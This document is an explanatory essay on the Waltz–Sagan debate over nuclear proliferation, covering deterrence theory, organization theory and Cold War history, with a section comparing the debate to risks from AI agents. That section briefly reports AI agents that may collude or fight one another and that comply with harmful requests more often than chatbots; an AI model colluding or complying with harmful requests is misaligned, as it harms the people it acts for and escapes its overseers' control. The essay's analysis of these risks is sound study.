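# The Waltz–Sagan debate on nuclear proliferation as a precedent for AI agents

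## What were Waltz and Sagan arguing about?

The Waltz–Sagan debate is a dispute in the study of international relations over what happens when more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist later at Columbia University, expected the slow spread of the weapons to make war rarer. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, expects it to make nuclear war more likely, either deliberate or accidental. They argued in print for about two decades, mostly in successive editions of a book they wrote together.

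Waltz and Sagan's disagreement about nuclear weapons rested on a disagreement about how to predict what a state would do. Waltz based his forecast on what the state stood to lose, while Sagan looked at how the armed services that keep the weapons work from day to day and was much more pessimistic.

### The terms

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguished deterrence from defence, which people conflate in everyday speech. A country defends itself by building fortifications and mustering troops to make an attack hard to carry out, as France did with the Maginot Line, its chain of forts along the German border. A country that can't stop an attacker's missiles may still deter the attack by threatening to retaliate with more damage than the attack could be worth. Its safety then depends on the attacker's decision. Rational deterrence theory is the view that a state will not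 attack if it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh the gains.

A threat to retaliate is empty if the attack destroys the weapons needed to carry it out. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter argued that even if the bombers were spread over ten places, each in a shelter that would survive unless it stood inside the bomb crater, the odds that any of them survived the attack would be about one in a million. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first attack. Even a large arsenal may lack it if the weapons are parked in the open.

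Preventive war is an attack on a rival that is growing stronger, launched now to avoid a worse war later. A country with nuclear weapons might, for example, bomb a hostile neighbour's reactors and laboratories years before the neighbour could use a weapon against it. In a pre-emptive attack, one side believes the other is about to strike and tries to destroy the other's forces first. Waltz observed that vulnerable forces encourage pre-emption. If each side could disarm the other in one surprise attack, each has a reason to go first, if only for fear that the other will. Second-strike capability removes that reason. It does less to discourage preventive war, because the temptation to attack is strongest before the rival can retaliate.

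Command and control means the people, rules and equipment through which leaders order the use of weapons and subordinates check and carry out the order. Wohlstetter set out six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear, from operating affordably and without accidents in peacetime to destroying the target. One of them was making and communicating the decision to retaliate. He also saw that clearing one hurdle can make another harder to clear. Scattered or mobile weapons are harder to destroy, but their survival may depend on scattering control over them too, which makes accidents harder to rule out.

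### The exchange, 1981 to 2013

The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published Waltz's 1981 essay, subtitled *More May Be Better*, in its Adelphi Papers series of monographs. He wrote of the "spread" of nuclear weapons rather than their "proliferation" because proliferation had until then been mostly vertical, with the great powers adding to their own stocks. Seven states, counting India and Israel, had joined the nuclear club in 35 years, and he supposed that ten, twelve or eighteen might belong to it some day.

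Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so severe, and so easy to foresee, that any government able to weigh them will stay out of a war that might lead to the weapons' use. He expected this to hold for new nuclear states as it had for the old ones. He therefore concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared", a phrase Sagan later quoted back at him. Waltz specified gradual spread because he thought rapid change in international conditions could be unsettling, and he considered it fortunate that the weapons were spreading slowly.

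In the mid-1980s, Sagan worked in the nuclear and chemical division of the staff serving the US Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officers. In 1993 he published *The Limits of Safety*, a book on accidents and American nuclear weapons. His answer to Waltz, "The Perils of Proliferation", appeared in the journal *International Security* in spring 1994, and he later revised it into a chapter, *More Will Be Worse*. Other scholars had already objected that deterrence might fail in particular regions. Sagan thought they lacked a theory of their own, and he built one from organization theory, the study of how large organizations behave, including their routines, limited attention and internal conflicts of interest.

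Sagan argued that military organizations have biases, inflexible routines and narrow interests that are likely to lead to failures of deterrence and to deliberate or accidental war. Strong civilian control can hold these tendencies in check, but he argued that many of the states that may acquire nuclear weapons will not have it.

In 1995, W. W. Norton published the two arguments together in a short book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz and Sagan each wrote a chapter and then a reply to the other's. That summer, the journal *Security Studies* ran a special section on the debate, with six review essays and a response from Sagan. The second edition, subtitled *A Debate Renewed*, followed in 2002. India and Pakistan had by then made their nuclear weapons public, and Waltz and Sagan added a chapter on the two countries and new passages on terrorism and missile defence.

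They continued to debate each other for years. Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2007 exchange about a nuclear Iran, which also included the political scientist Richard Betts, and another from 2010 on whether to aim at abolishing nuclear weapons. The third edition of their book, *An Enduring Debate* (2012), included the argument over abolition and a chapter on Iraq, North Korea and Iran that Waltz and Sagan wrote with Mira Rapp-Hooper. In 2013, the year Waltz died, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published an article they wrote together about political scientists and historians who study nuclear weapons.

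### Three requirements of stable deterrence

Sagan organised the dispute around three conditions that two hostile states must meet if nuclear deterrence between them is to last:

1. There must be no preventive war while a rival is arming. One state will usually have nuclear weapons before the other does, and it must not use the interval to attack.
2. Both states must have forces that can survive a first strike and still retaliate.
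3. Neither arsenal may be prone to accidental or unauthorized use.

Sagan took these conditions from rational deterrence theory itself, so he and Waltz had common ground. Each covers a situation in which the threat of retaliation gives no protection by itself. While the weaker side is still arming, it cannot yet make a nuclear threat. Once it has nuclear forces, a first strike might destroy its ability to retaliate if those forces are vulnerable. Fear of punishment restrains people who are deciding whether to attack, but it cannot prevent accidents such as a radar fault or a dropped warhead. The other country may still mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Sagan put unauthorized use in the same category as accidents. When an officer fires without orders, the government has made no decision that a threat could have influenced.

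For each condition, Sagan compared the optimists' prediction with the one he drew from organization theory, then turned to the historical record. He began with the United States, which he meant as a hard test of his own argument. Its armed forces are highly professional and under firm civilian control, so any trouble he found there was likely to be worse elsewhere.

Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet all three conditions because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan did not dispute that, but he objected that Waltz was using a description of what rational states ought to do to predict what real states will do. Unlike psychological critics of deterrence, who had based their case on mad or stupid leaders, Sagan described leaders who mean to act rationally. He argued that the organizations beneath them shape what they believe, which options they see and how subordinates carry out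 their decisions.

Waltz and Sagan both wanted to avoid nuclear war, and both would have told a new nuclear state to protect its missiles and keep them under strict control. They disagreed about whether it would do so. These different predictions led them to give the United States opposite advice. Sagan wanted it to keep resisting the spread of nuclear weapons, while Waltz thought it had worried too much about their spread. The National Interest's *A TNI Classic* also records Waltz's view that abolishing the weapons would make the world safe for a third world war. If Waltz had come to believe that armies would mishandle the weapons, he would have lost his main reason for welcoming their spread.

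*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the second edition in The National Interest, argued that Sagan and Waltz agree so much that there seems to be little left to debate. If Sagan objects only to bad management, he has in effect granted that well-managed nuclear weapons would keep the peace. The review doubted even that, arguing that each side would be tempted to exploit the other's fear of war even if both had invulnerable forces. The objection to Sagan is logically fair, but it does little to weaken his position. He claims that good management can't be counted on, so a peace that depends on it is unsafe even if it is possible in principle.

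In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, called the book a great teaching tool and the debate a completely unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. He is right about the stakes, but his point applies less to the evidence. Waltz made a claim about how likely war is, and a single nuclear disaster, however terrible, would not settle whether there would have been less war with fewer nuclear states.

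### The same question about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, choosing and taking actions. A user often sets the goal in ordinary language. Developers give the agent tools such as memory, web browsers and a computer interface (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Agents also interact with one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, noted that groups of advanced agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to commanders in battle.

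Researchers explain the dangers of such groups in two ways, by the agents' incentives and by the structure of the system. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They also list risk factors that hardly depend on incentives, such as the way a small change can spread through a network. In a footnote, they allow that in some cases the critical feature is the agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever their objectives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, likewise defines multi-agent risk as harm that arises from incentives, the structure of the system, or both.

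Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focused mainly on incentives. He drew on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and on political scientists' models of why rational states go to war to ask when powerful AI systems might fight or extort one another. But he warned that these systems may not behave like rational agents, since some may follow a mix of decision rules that no single set of preferences can describe.

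There is already a hint that the arrangements around a model matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models working as chatbots. The difference lies in how developers have set the model to work. This falls short of an army pursuing its own aims, and the finding concerns misuse by people more than conflict between agents.

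The comparison between these discussions and the Waltz–Sagan debate is an inference from the similarity of the problems. How far it holds depends on what in an AI system corresponds to the state and what corresponds to the organization. But if AI agents can harm one another or the people they act for, we face a choice recognisably like the one between Waltz and Sagan, whether to predict the agents' conduct from their incentives or from how they are built and run.

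## Why did Waltz expect more nuclear states to mean fewer wars?

Waltz treated war as something governments choose when they expect to gain by it. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own safety. He expected war to become rarer as the likely losses grew relative to what a state could win. He gave two reasons why the great powers had not fought one another since 1945. The division of the world between two superpowers had made threats easier to judge, and nuclear weapons had made war frighteningly destructive. He found it odd that many people expected new nuclear states to fight one another when the old ones had not.

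Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz*, recalls that Waltz himself, in his first book in 1959, mocked the prophets who had expected new weapons such as dynamite to end war. Nuclear weapons would need more than greater destructive power to succeed where dynamite had failed, and in 1981 Waltz argued that they also make the damage easy to foresee.

### Damage that anyone can foresee

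Governments often enter conventional wars because they misjudge who will win, and they take the risk because they expect even defeat to be distant and limited. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win while believing their forces were about equal. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States hoping that Germany would beat the Soviet Union and that the Americans would tire of the war after a year or two. Waltz thought that Britain and France had blundered into the Crimean War of the 1850s with only vague plans because they expected to win easily.

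A government facing a nuclear enemy needs only a rough idea of how many warheads could reach it, not a forecast of who would win, because each warhead could wreck a city. Hardly any gain is worth losing two cities, so it matters little to the decision whether the enemy could destroy two or ten, and even wide errors in estimating its forces do little harm. New technology doesn't change the estimate much either. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because it could outrange and outgun them, but an old missile that survives an attack can still destroy a city, because it doesn't have to fight other missiles.

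By the same reasoning, a small arsenal should be enough to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had said that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. Would Libya try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons, he asked, if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi? To be sure of avoiding retaliation, an attacker would have to know how many warheads the victim had, where each one was, and that nobody would move or fire any of them before the strike arrived. A country with ten warheads could set out ten dummies beside them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles on the island, but it would not guarantee destroying the rest.

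Waltz applied the same test to China. A 1979 study had doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union, because its missiles were unreliable, its bombers were obsolete and the Soviets had probably located nearly all of them. Waltz thought Soviet leaders would draw the opposite conclusion, because any missiles they had not located might reach Moscow.

He also expected nuclear weapons to reduce what a state could gain from war. The closer an attacker comes to a decisive victory, the more likely it is to provoke retaliation, so only small gains are safe to pursue. Few governments will run large risks for small gains. A state that relies on retaliation also has less need for buffer territory, which removes an old motive for conquest.

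Waltz's argument doesn't require rulers to calculate carefully. He borrowed the Israeli scholar Shai Feldman's observation that Arab leaders avoided extreme risks simply because they, like other rulers, were "sensitive to costs". A ruler only has to see that losing cities would be a disaster and want to avoid it. Sagan objected that Waltz was still assuming rationality, and quoted a passage in which Waltz accepted that term. But the assumption is modest, and examples of ignorant or hot-tempered rulers do little to refute it.

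Craig finds a different problem with Waltz's argument. In his general theory of international politics, Waltz explained war by the absence of a world government and set aside the qualities of particular states and leaders. But his optimism about nuclear weapons depends on leaders' common sense, which that theory left out.

### A worked example

Waltz put none of this in symbols, but a short calculation with invented figures makes the size of his safety margin clear. Suppose a state would gain G from an attack that went unpunished and lose L if the victim retaliated. If it does nothing, it neither gains nor loses. Let r be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. The attack is then worth, on average,

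(1 − r) × G − r × L

and this is above zero only if r is less than G/(G + L).

If L is 100 times G, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. A state that sees even a 1% chance of retaliation does better not to attack. If the true chance is 50% and the attacker underestimates it tenfold, at 5%, it still expects to lose about four times G on average. It would have to underestimate the chance about fiftyfold for attacking to seem worthwhile.

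If the same state also underestimates the damage tenfold, taking L to be only 10 times G, the threshold rises to about 9%. Its mistaken estimate of 5% is now below the threshold, so it attacks. Waltz would answer that it is hard to underestimate the damage so badly, since anyone can picture the loss of a city. His argument therefore depends heavily on rulers foreseeing the damage correctly, even if they get the odds wrong.

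The calculation assumes that the victim might retaliate. But a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the enemy's cities and may provoke more strikes on its own, so an attacker might expect it to hold back. Zagare (2023) argues that classical deterrence theory is logically inconsistent here, because it assumes the same players are rational when they are deterred and irrational when they carry out their own threats. Waltz had considered the problem and thought it mattered little, since "no state can bet heavily on another state's rationality". The calculation supports him, because if a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, so is a slight doubt about whether the victim would act rationally. But peace then depends partly on each government's suspicion that the other might act irrationally.

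The inequality treats the state as a unitary actor, with one decision maker and one set of goals, and it applies only when that decision maker is choosing whether to attack. It does not cover a crew that fires a missile without orders, or a faulty warning that sets off a launch no one in authority has decided on, because in those cases nobody has compared G with L. Raising L to 1,000 times G would cut the threshold for a deliberate attack to about 0.1%, but it would not change the chance of an unauthorized or accidental launch. Waltz trusted new nuclear states to prevent such launches because they had every incentive to do so.

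### Unstable governments, bitter neighbours and reckless rulers

Critics worried less about the logic than about who would hold the weapons, and some feared that unstable governments would lose control of them. Waltz replied that a nuclear programme takes years of steady administration, so governments struggling to survive are unlikely to begin one. He also argued that soldiers who want to seize or keep power prefer troops and aircraft because these are more useful for that purpose. A country might still acquire the weapons in calm times and fall into turmoil later, but he couldn't see whom a faction would aim them at. If one side in a civil war did fire a warhead at the other's stronghold, he thought the result would be a national tragedy rather than an international one.

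Waltz saw no close connection between how much states hate one another and how much they will risk, so he did not share the fear that neighbours who hated each other would be unable to hold back. He pointed out that the Soviet Union and China had been bitter enemies along a very long border, and that nuclear weapons had made them deal cautiously with each other. He also noted that more than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syria's in three, and he doubted that either government would risk those cities to destroy Israel.

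Waltz's examples of supposedly irrational rulers were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya. Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped goading Britain once it seemed the British might send troops. Qaddafi's forces and Egypt's raided each other in July 1977, but both governments kept the fighting limited. Neither Amin nor Qaddafi had nuclear weapons, so these cases show only that brutal or erratic men may respond to threats against their own rule. Waltz's argument depends mostly on that point, but two rulers are a small sample.

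A desperate ruler is harder to deter, because doing nothing may be ruinous too. If a state expects to lose D by holding back, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it in the worked example rises from G/(G + L) to (G + D)/(G + L). If L is still 100 times G and D is 50 times G, the state will attack unless it thinks the chance of retaliation is greater than about 50%. Wohlstetter had imagined Soviet leaders in this position striking first to save a collapsing regime. Waltz objected that Wohlstetter never explained how a nuclear strike would save the regime, or why other countries would have let matters go so far. He argued that nobody would press a nuclear state to the point of decisive defeat.

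Waltz gave a similar answer about Hitler. He thought the threat of massive destruction in Germany would have restrained Hitler in the 1930s, when Hitler's calculations were still realistic. By 1945 Hitler might have fired nuclear weapons whatever the consequences, but Waltz noted that when Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early that year, no one carried out the order. This argument relies on subordinates disobeying, which is a reasonable hope but doesn't follow from rational deterrence theory, and subordinates who may disobey orders may also fire when told not to.

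### The conditions he attached

Waltz thought a state needed a second-strike force that did not depend on firing early, in response to what might be a false alarm. He believed even poor states could build one, because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and move.

A rival might still attack a country before its nuclear force was ready. Early in a nuclear programme, the attacker needn't fear a nuclear reply, but the victim can start again unless the attacker is willing to occupy the country or keep bombing it. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981, and Waltz judged that the raid had made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons and more secretive about it. Later in a programme, the attacker can no longer be sure that the victim has no usable bomb. Waltz concluded that preventive war would seldom look attractive, though the Israeli raid showed that a government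 may try it anyway.

Above all, Waltz thought the spread had to be slow, because states needed time to learn to live with nuclear weapons and to understand the limits they place on behaviour. He did not ask the United States to promote the spread, because he said that doing so would replace one extreme policy with another. He wanted it to judge each case separately, sometimes pressing a country to stop and sometimes quietly accepting its programme.

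He did not specify the rate at which gradual spread would become too rapid, perhaps because he thought rapid spread was unlikely. Almost thirty years later, in *Waltz Responds*, he recalled President Kennedy's speculation in 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen to twenty by 1975. The number actually peaked at ten, when some of the states that succeeded the Soviet Union inherited weapons. It then fell to seven, and by 2010 it was nine. Waltz gave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty no credit for this. He thought most countries felt secure enough without nuclear weapons. If treaties and American pressure had in fact been holding the number down, relaxing them could have produced the rapid spread he warned against.

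### A formal case for selective spread

Other political scientists reached similar conclusions. John Mearsheimer thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had nuclear weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) made the most formal argument in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may turn nuclear, while a conflict between two nuclear states is unlikely to, because each fears retaliation. On these assumptions, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance of a conflict between two states turning nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

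If one of ten states has nuclear weapons, there are nine pairs of states in which only one side has them. A second nuclear state raises the number of these unequal pairs to 16, and five nuclear states raise it to 25. The number then falls with each additional nuclear state, reaching zero when all ten have the weapons.

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker also modelled what a state could expect to gain from starting a conflict when both sides, one side or neither had nuclear weapons. They found that the historical evidence fitted their assumption about deterrence, and concluded that proliferation may be less dangerous than leaving one side without the weapons.

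Their curve fits poorly with Waltz's advice, because a slow spread would keep the world in the middle of the curve, where unequal pairs are most numerous, for a long time. Choosing carefully who gets the weapons would help. As Sagan describes their proposal, the weapons would go to non-nuclear states that face nuclear-armed adversaries. Arming a country with a single enemy could then remove one unequal pair without creating another, but arming a country that also has non-nuclear enemies would create new ones.

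The fall to zero also depends on assuming that there is no risk of war between two nuclear states. Ten nuclear states make 45 pairs. If each pair carried a fifth of the risk of an unequal pair, the total risk would be the same as in a world with one nuclear state and nine non-nuclear states. Accidents and false warnings could create such a risk even if no government chose to attack.

### A contest of resolve

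Marc Trachtenberg, the historian who reviewed the debate for The National Interest, thought Waltz had misdescribed how wars begin. Waltz imagined an attacker who weighs the risk and a defender who threatens to retaliate. But in 1914 it was hard to say whether Germany started the war by invading Belgium or Russia did by mobilizing a few days earlier. In 1939 Germany and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland, and neither would. Trachtenberg asked which of them would have held back if both had had nuclear weapons.

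In a confrontation like that, each side knows that the other is also afraid and can try to exploit that fear. Suppose a government accepts Waltz's argument and concludes that its rival will never run even a 1% risk of nuclear war over anything short of its vital interests. It then has good reason to make threats, because it expects the rival to give in. If the rival reasons the same way, both will refuse to back down. Trachtenberg adopted the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that such crises become contests in risk-taking, which the side with the stronger nerves wins. Because a reputation for toughness helps in the next crisis, Trachtenberg expected states to become more stubborn over time.

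Theorists often modelled the problem as the game of Chicken, in which each of two states either stands firm or gives way. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, by Zagare and Slantchev, gives payoffs from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. If one state stands firm and the other gives way, the first gets 4 and the second gets 2. If both give way, they compromise and get 3 each. If both stand firm, they fight and get 1 each. Compromise is unstable because a state that expects the other to give way does better by standing firm, so the horror of war doesn't by itself produce a settlement.

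Schelling attributed the long peace between the superpowers to each side's fear that even a minor challenge might start an escalation neither could control. Waltz borrowed this idea when he discussed whether threats to retaliate are credible. The idea is awkward for him because it implies that the risk of losing control helps deter states, and that states with perfectly controlled arsenals could challenge each other more aggressively.

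Trachtenberg also disputed Waltz's reading of the Cold War. In 1962 American leaders accepted a showdown over the missiles in Cuba, although Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said at the time that a crisis "could well lead to general war". Trachtenberg thought that without a settlement the United States would probably have invaded the island at the end of October, even though it believed some of the missiles would be working by then. Backing down would have had serious consequences, so American leaders accepted a risk far above the 1% in the worked example. Soviet foreign policy became tougher after the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, whereas Waltz would have expected more caution.

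Waltz expected that if deterrence failed, a few carefully chosen nuclear strikes would sober both sides and end the fighting. But President Eisenhower said privately that once the United States and the Soviet Union started firing nuclear weapons at each other, the United States would have to continue until the Soviet Union was destroyed. Trachtenberg attributed the peace of those years largely to American superiority, which pressed the Soviet Union to yield in a crisis. By about 1963, when that superiority had gone, the two governments had reached political understandings that made a crisis less likely.

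The best reply from Waltz's side is that two countries in a dispute can usually tell which has more resolve and which would give way. Waltz argued that a country ordinarily cares more about keeping its own territory than an attacker cares about taking some of it, and that both know this. For example, when Hungarians rebelled in 1956, the United States assured the Soviet Union that it would not interfere, and Soviet probes in Berlin were tentative and easy to reverse. In a 1990 article that Craig quotes, Waltz added that leaders in a showdown stop weighing the merits of escalation and ask only "how do we get out of this mess?"

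This reply is strongest where one country threatens another's undisputed homeland. Waltz conceded that deterrent threats don't cover territory whose ownership is in doubt, and he quoted a remark that Israel would hardly commit national suicide to keep Hebron. The stakes were harder to compare in Trachtenberg's Cold War crises, because neither Cuba nor Berlin was a superpower's home territory and each side could persuade itself that the other had less to lose. Nuclear weapons may therefore protect a state from conquest but still leave it exposed to a crisis that becomes a war neither side intended. The superpowers got through all their crises without fighting each other, which supports Waltz's view. In 2010 he went further in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, writing that nuclear states had never fought one another, though India and Pakistan had fought at Kargil in 1999.

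## Why did Sagan expect military organizations to undermine deterrence?

Waltz and Trachtenberg disagreed about how two governments would behave in a crisis, but both wrote as if each government made its own choices. Sagan questioned this in his chapter *More Will Be Worse*. He wrote that political scientists assume states act rationally because the assumption gives them a simple way to infer a state's behaviour from its interests. He preferred to start with the armed services that store, guard and move nuclear weapons and would have to fire them.

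### Limited attention and divided interests

Sagan took two ideas from organization theory. One is bounded rationality, the idea that decision makers pursue goals with limited information, attention and ability to calculate. A large organization can't reason through every case, so it coordinates its members through standing procedures, which govern most of what it does. Its members often accept the first option that is good enough, which theorists call satisficing. They look for information where their experience, training and current duties have taught them to look, and may miss a danger elsewhere.

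Bounded rationality also leads to goal displacement, in which people become so attached to a narrow measure of success that they forget its purpose. For instance, an air force might judge itself by how many bombers it owns and give little thought to whether they would survive an attack on their bases.

The other idea is that organizations are full of conflict. Sagan quoted the sociologist Charles Perrow's observation that sales and production staff quarrel in every firm, as do treatment and custodial staff in prisons. In the armed forces, weapon crews have different interests from their commanders, and each service has different interests from the joint staff above it. A navy that protects its budget and independence is acting rationally in its own interest, but it may leave the country less safe.

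Unlike the psychological critique, neither idea requires a foolish or unstable leader. Sagan found his first examples in the American air force and navy, so he is not easily accused of seeing the Third World's inhabitants "in the old imperial manner", as Waltz said of people who feared nuclear weapons there. Sagan applied the same reasoning to India and Pakistan in an article whose abstract appears on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page. He wrote that pessimists about the two countries start from the fact that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons.

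According to an abstract of Sagan's work on an American nuclear alert in October 1969, officers fought some of the president's orders, manipulated or ignored others, and often followed them only in part. They carried out some orders more vigorously when this suited their own commands. Sagan concluded that the alert was only "loosely coupled" to the president's orders. A Soviet analyst might have tried to infer the president's intentions from American force movements, but those movements partly reflected the preferences of American commanders.

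Sagan's theory predicts the most trouble where civilian control of the military is weakest, so the United States, where that control is strong, served as a hard test. In some of the states that might acquire nuclear weapons, officers run the government or dominate weak civilian leaders. In others, civilian rulers fear a coup and promote officers for loyalty over competence. He argued that armies that focus on domestic politics become worse at fighting and at managing a deterrent.

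The United States is a hard test of Sagan's argument because its civilian control is strong, but it is an easier test in other respects. It had a vast arsenal, and its services competed for money and missions. A country with a dozen warheads under one command has less room for such rivalries, so the problems in the American forces may not be worse elsewhere.

### Why officers might favour preventive war

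Waltz argued that soldiers were no more warlike than civilians and no more likely to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan accepted that this might be true of military intervention in general. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, for example, President Truman's senior military and civilian advisers both recommended against using the atomic bomb there.

Sagan gave five reasons to expect officers to look more kindly on preventive war in particular:

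1. People who choose a military career, and then absorb its outlook, tend to see war as inevitable in the long run. If war is coming anyway, it seems better to fight while one is ahead.
2. Officers learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces. Diplomatic, moral and domestic political costs weigh less with them than with civilian officials.
3. They favour offensive doctrines and decisive operations, which let them use their prepared plans under conditions they control.
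4. Like most organizations, armed services plan in small steps, so they concentrate on the coming campaign and neglect the problems that would follow it.
5. Officers regard managing the postwar world as the politicians' job.

The American record fits Sagan's argument fairly well. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a top-secret report that the United States should not let an aggressor strike the first blow. Truman rejected preventive war, calling it a weapon of dictators in a 1950 broadcast. NSC-68, a National Security Council paper from April of that year, also argued against it. NSC-68 held that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. It added that the attack would be repugnant to many Americans and to the allies whose help the United States would need afterwards.

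Truman fired the commandant of the Air War College that September for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press. After that, most senior officers were careful in public, but several of the air force's leading generals still expressed sympathy for the idea in private. Some civilians were also sympathetic, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Truman's own navy secretary. But Sagan found that officers were the most numerous and persistent advocates inside the government.

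The idea of preventive war returned under President Eisenhower. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the air force, sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis". He warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, and that American survival would then depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". He argued that if the United States had not achieved its objectives by other means before then, it had to be militarily ready for decisions that might involve general war.

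An Air War College study, Project Control, proposed taking over Soviet airspace and threatening massive bombing unless the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, welcomed it enthusiastically in July 1954. State Department officials complained that it amounted to preventive war. That November, Radford told the National Security Council that the Joint Chiefs could guarantee a successful outcome in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had a large supply of atomic weapons.

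Eisenhower refused, though he had no moral objection to preventive war. He doubted that war was inevitable, and hoped that containment would eventually lead the Soviet people to overthrow their system. He also worried about what would follow a victory, which Sagan thought officers would neglect. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine that they had destroyed every important Soviet city within a day. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he said, warning that they would face starvation and disorder from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

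Waltz had said that even a rudimentary nuclear force would remove the incentive for preventive war. Sagan's evidence counts against this claim. Twining and Radford were writing and speaking four and five years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the existence of a Soviet arsenal made them more anxious to act soon. Sagan did not claim that the United States had come close to attacking, or that civilians could never rationally choose preventive war.

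A similar split appeared over China. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs thought a conventional attack on its nuclear sites was feasible but also recommended considering nuclear weapons. State Department officials expected a nuclear China to remain weak and cautious. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations sounded out the Soviet Union about joining or at least tolerating an attack, but gave up the idea partly because they feared Soviet retaliation. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China and practiced bombing mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Politburo, the Soviet political leadership, did not approve the strike.

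In all these cases the civilians prevailed. Sagan used Pakistan, where the army has governed for much of the country's history, to show what happens when they cannot. In 1962 senior officers urged its military ruler, Ayub Khan, to attack India while the Indian army was fighting China, and he declined. In 1965 his government went to war to try to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so Pakistan's leaders did not face the threat of nuclear retaliation that Waltz expected to restrain such attacks. Civilian governments can also choose to attack preventively, as Israel's elected leaders did when they ordered the 1981 raid on Iraq.

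### Why armed services neglect survivable forces

Sagan doubted that an armed service left to itwould give priority to second-strike capability, even if it is as easy to achieve as Waltz thought. This is partly because services want more weapons and people, and concrete shelters and trains to carry missiles use up money that could buy them. A military lobby can therefore produce a large arsenal that is still easy to destroy.

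Armed services are also attached to their traditional work, which scholars of organizations call their essence. The navy's leaders had not wanted the ballistic-missile submarine, which became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. In the early 1950s they feared that missiles would take money from traditional navy programmes, and insisted that Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear bomber command, pay for them. Even the submariners were unenthusiastic, because they thought submarines existed to sink ships. Supporters of the Polaris missile inside the navy had to get an endorsement from the Killian Committee, a group of civilian outsiders.

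The air force was just as slow to develop intercontinental missiles. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, ranked them sixth among the weapons he wanted, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. The air force funded them properly only after the Killian Committee made them a national priority and civilian officials in the Pentagon threatened to create a separate agency for them.

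Strategic Air Command's bombers were vulnerable because of habits left over from the Second World War, when nobody had been able to bomb long-range bomber bases. The command planned to fly the force in a crisis to overseas bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could easily reach it. Air force regulations increased the danger by crowding each base's facilities together to save on pipes, utilities and roads. RAND analysts led by Wohlstetter pointed out the vulnerability in the mid-1950s, but officers resisted the study because they feared outside interference, embarrassment before Congress and damage to morale. The analysts bypassed them and briefed senior air force leaders, after which the command moved to bases in the United States and refuelled its bombers in flight.

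Officers who plan to strike first, or to launch as soon as they receive a warning, also see little reason to spend money on protecting their forces from attack. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force parked most of its aircraft wing tip to wing tip, which made them easier to launch in a first strike but also easier to destroy. Egypt had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, and President Nasser had boasted that Israel's fear of them was a deterrent. His air force flew defensive patrols every dawn and ended them at 7:30. The Israelis noticed this and attacked at 7:45, when the planes had landed to refuel and the crews were having breakfast.

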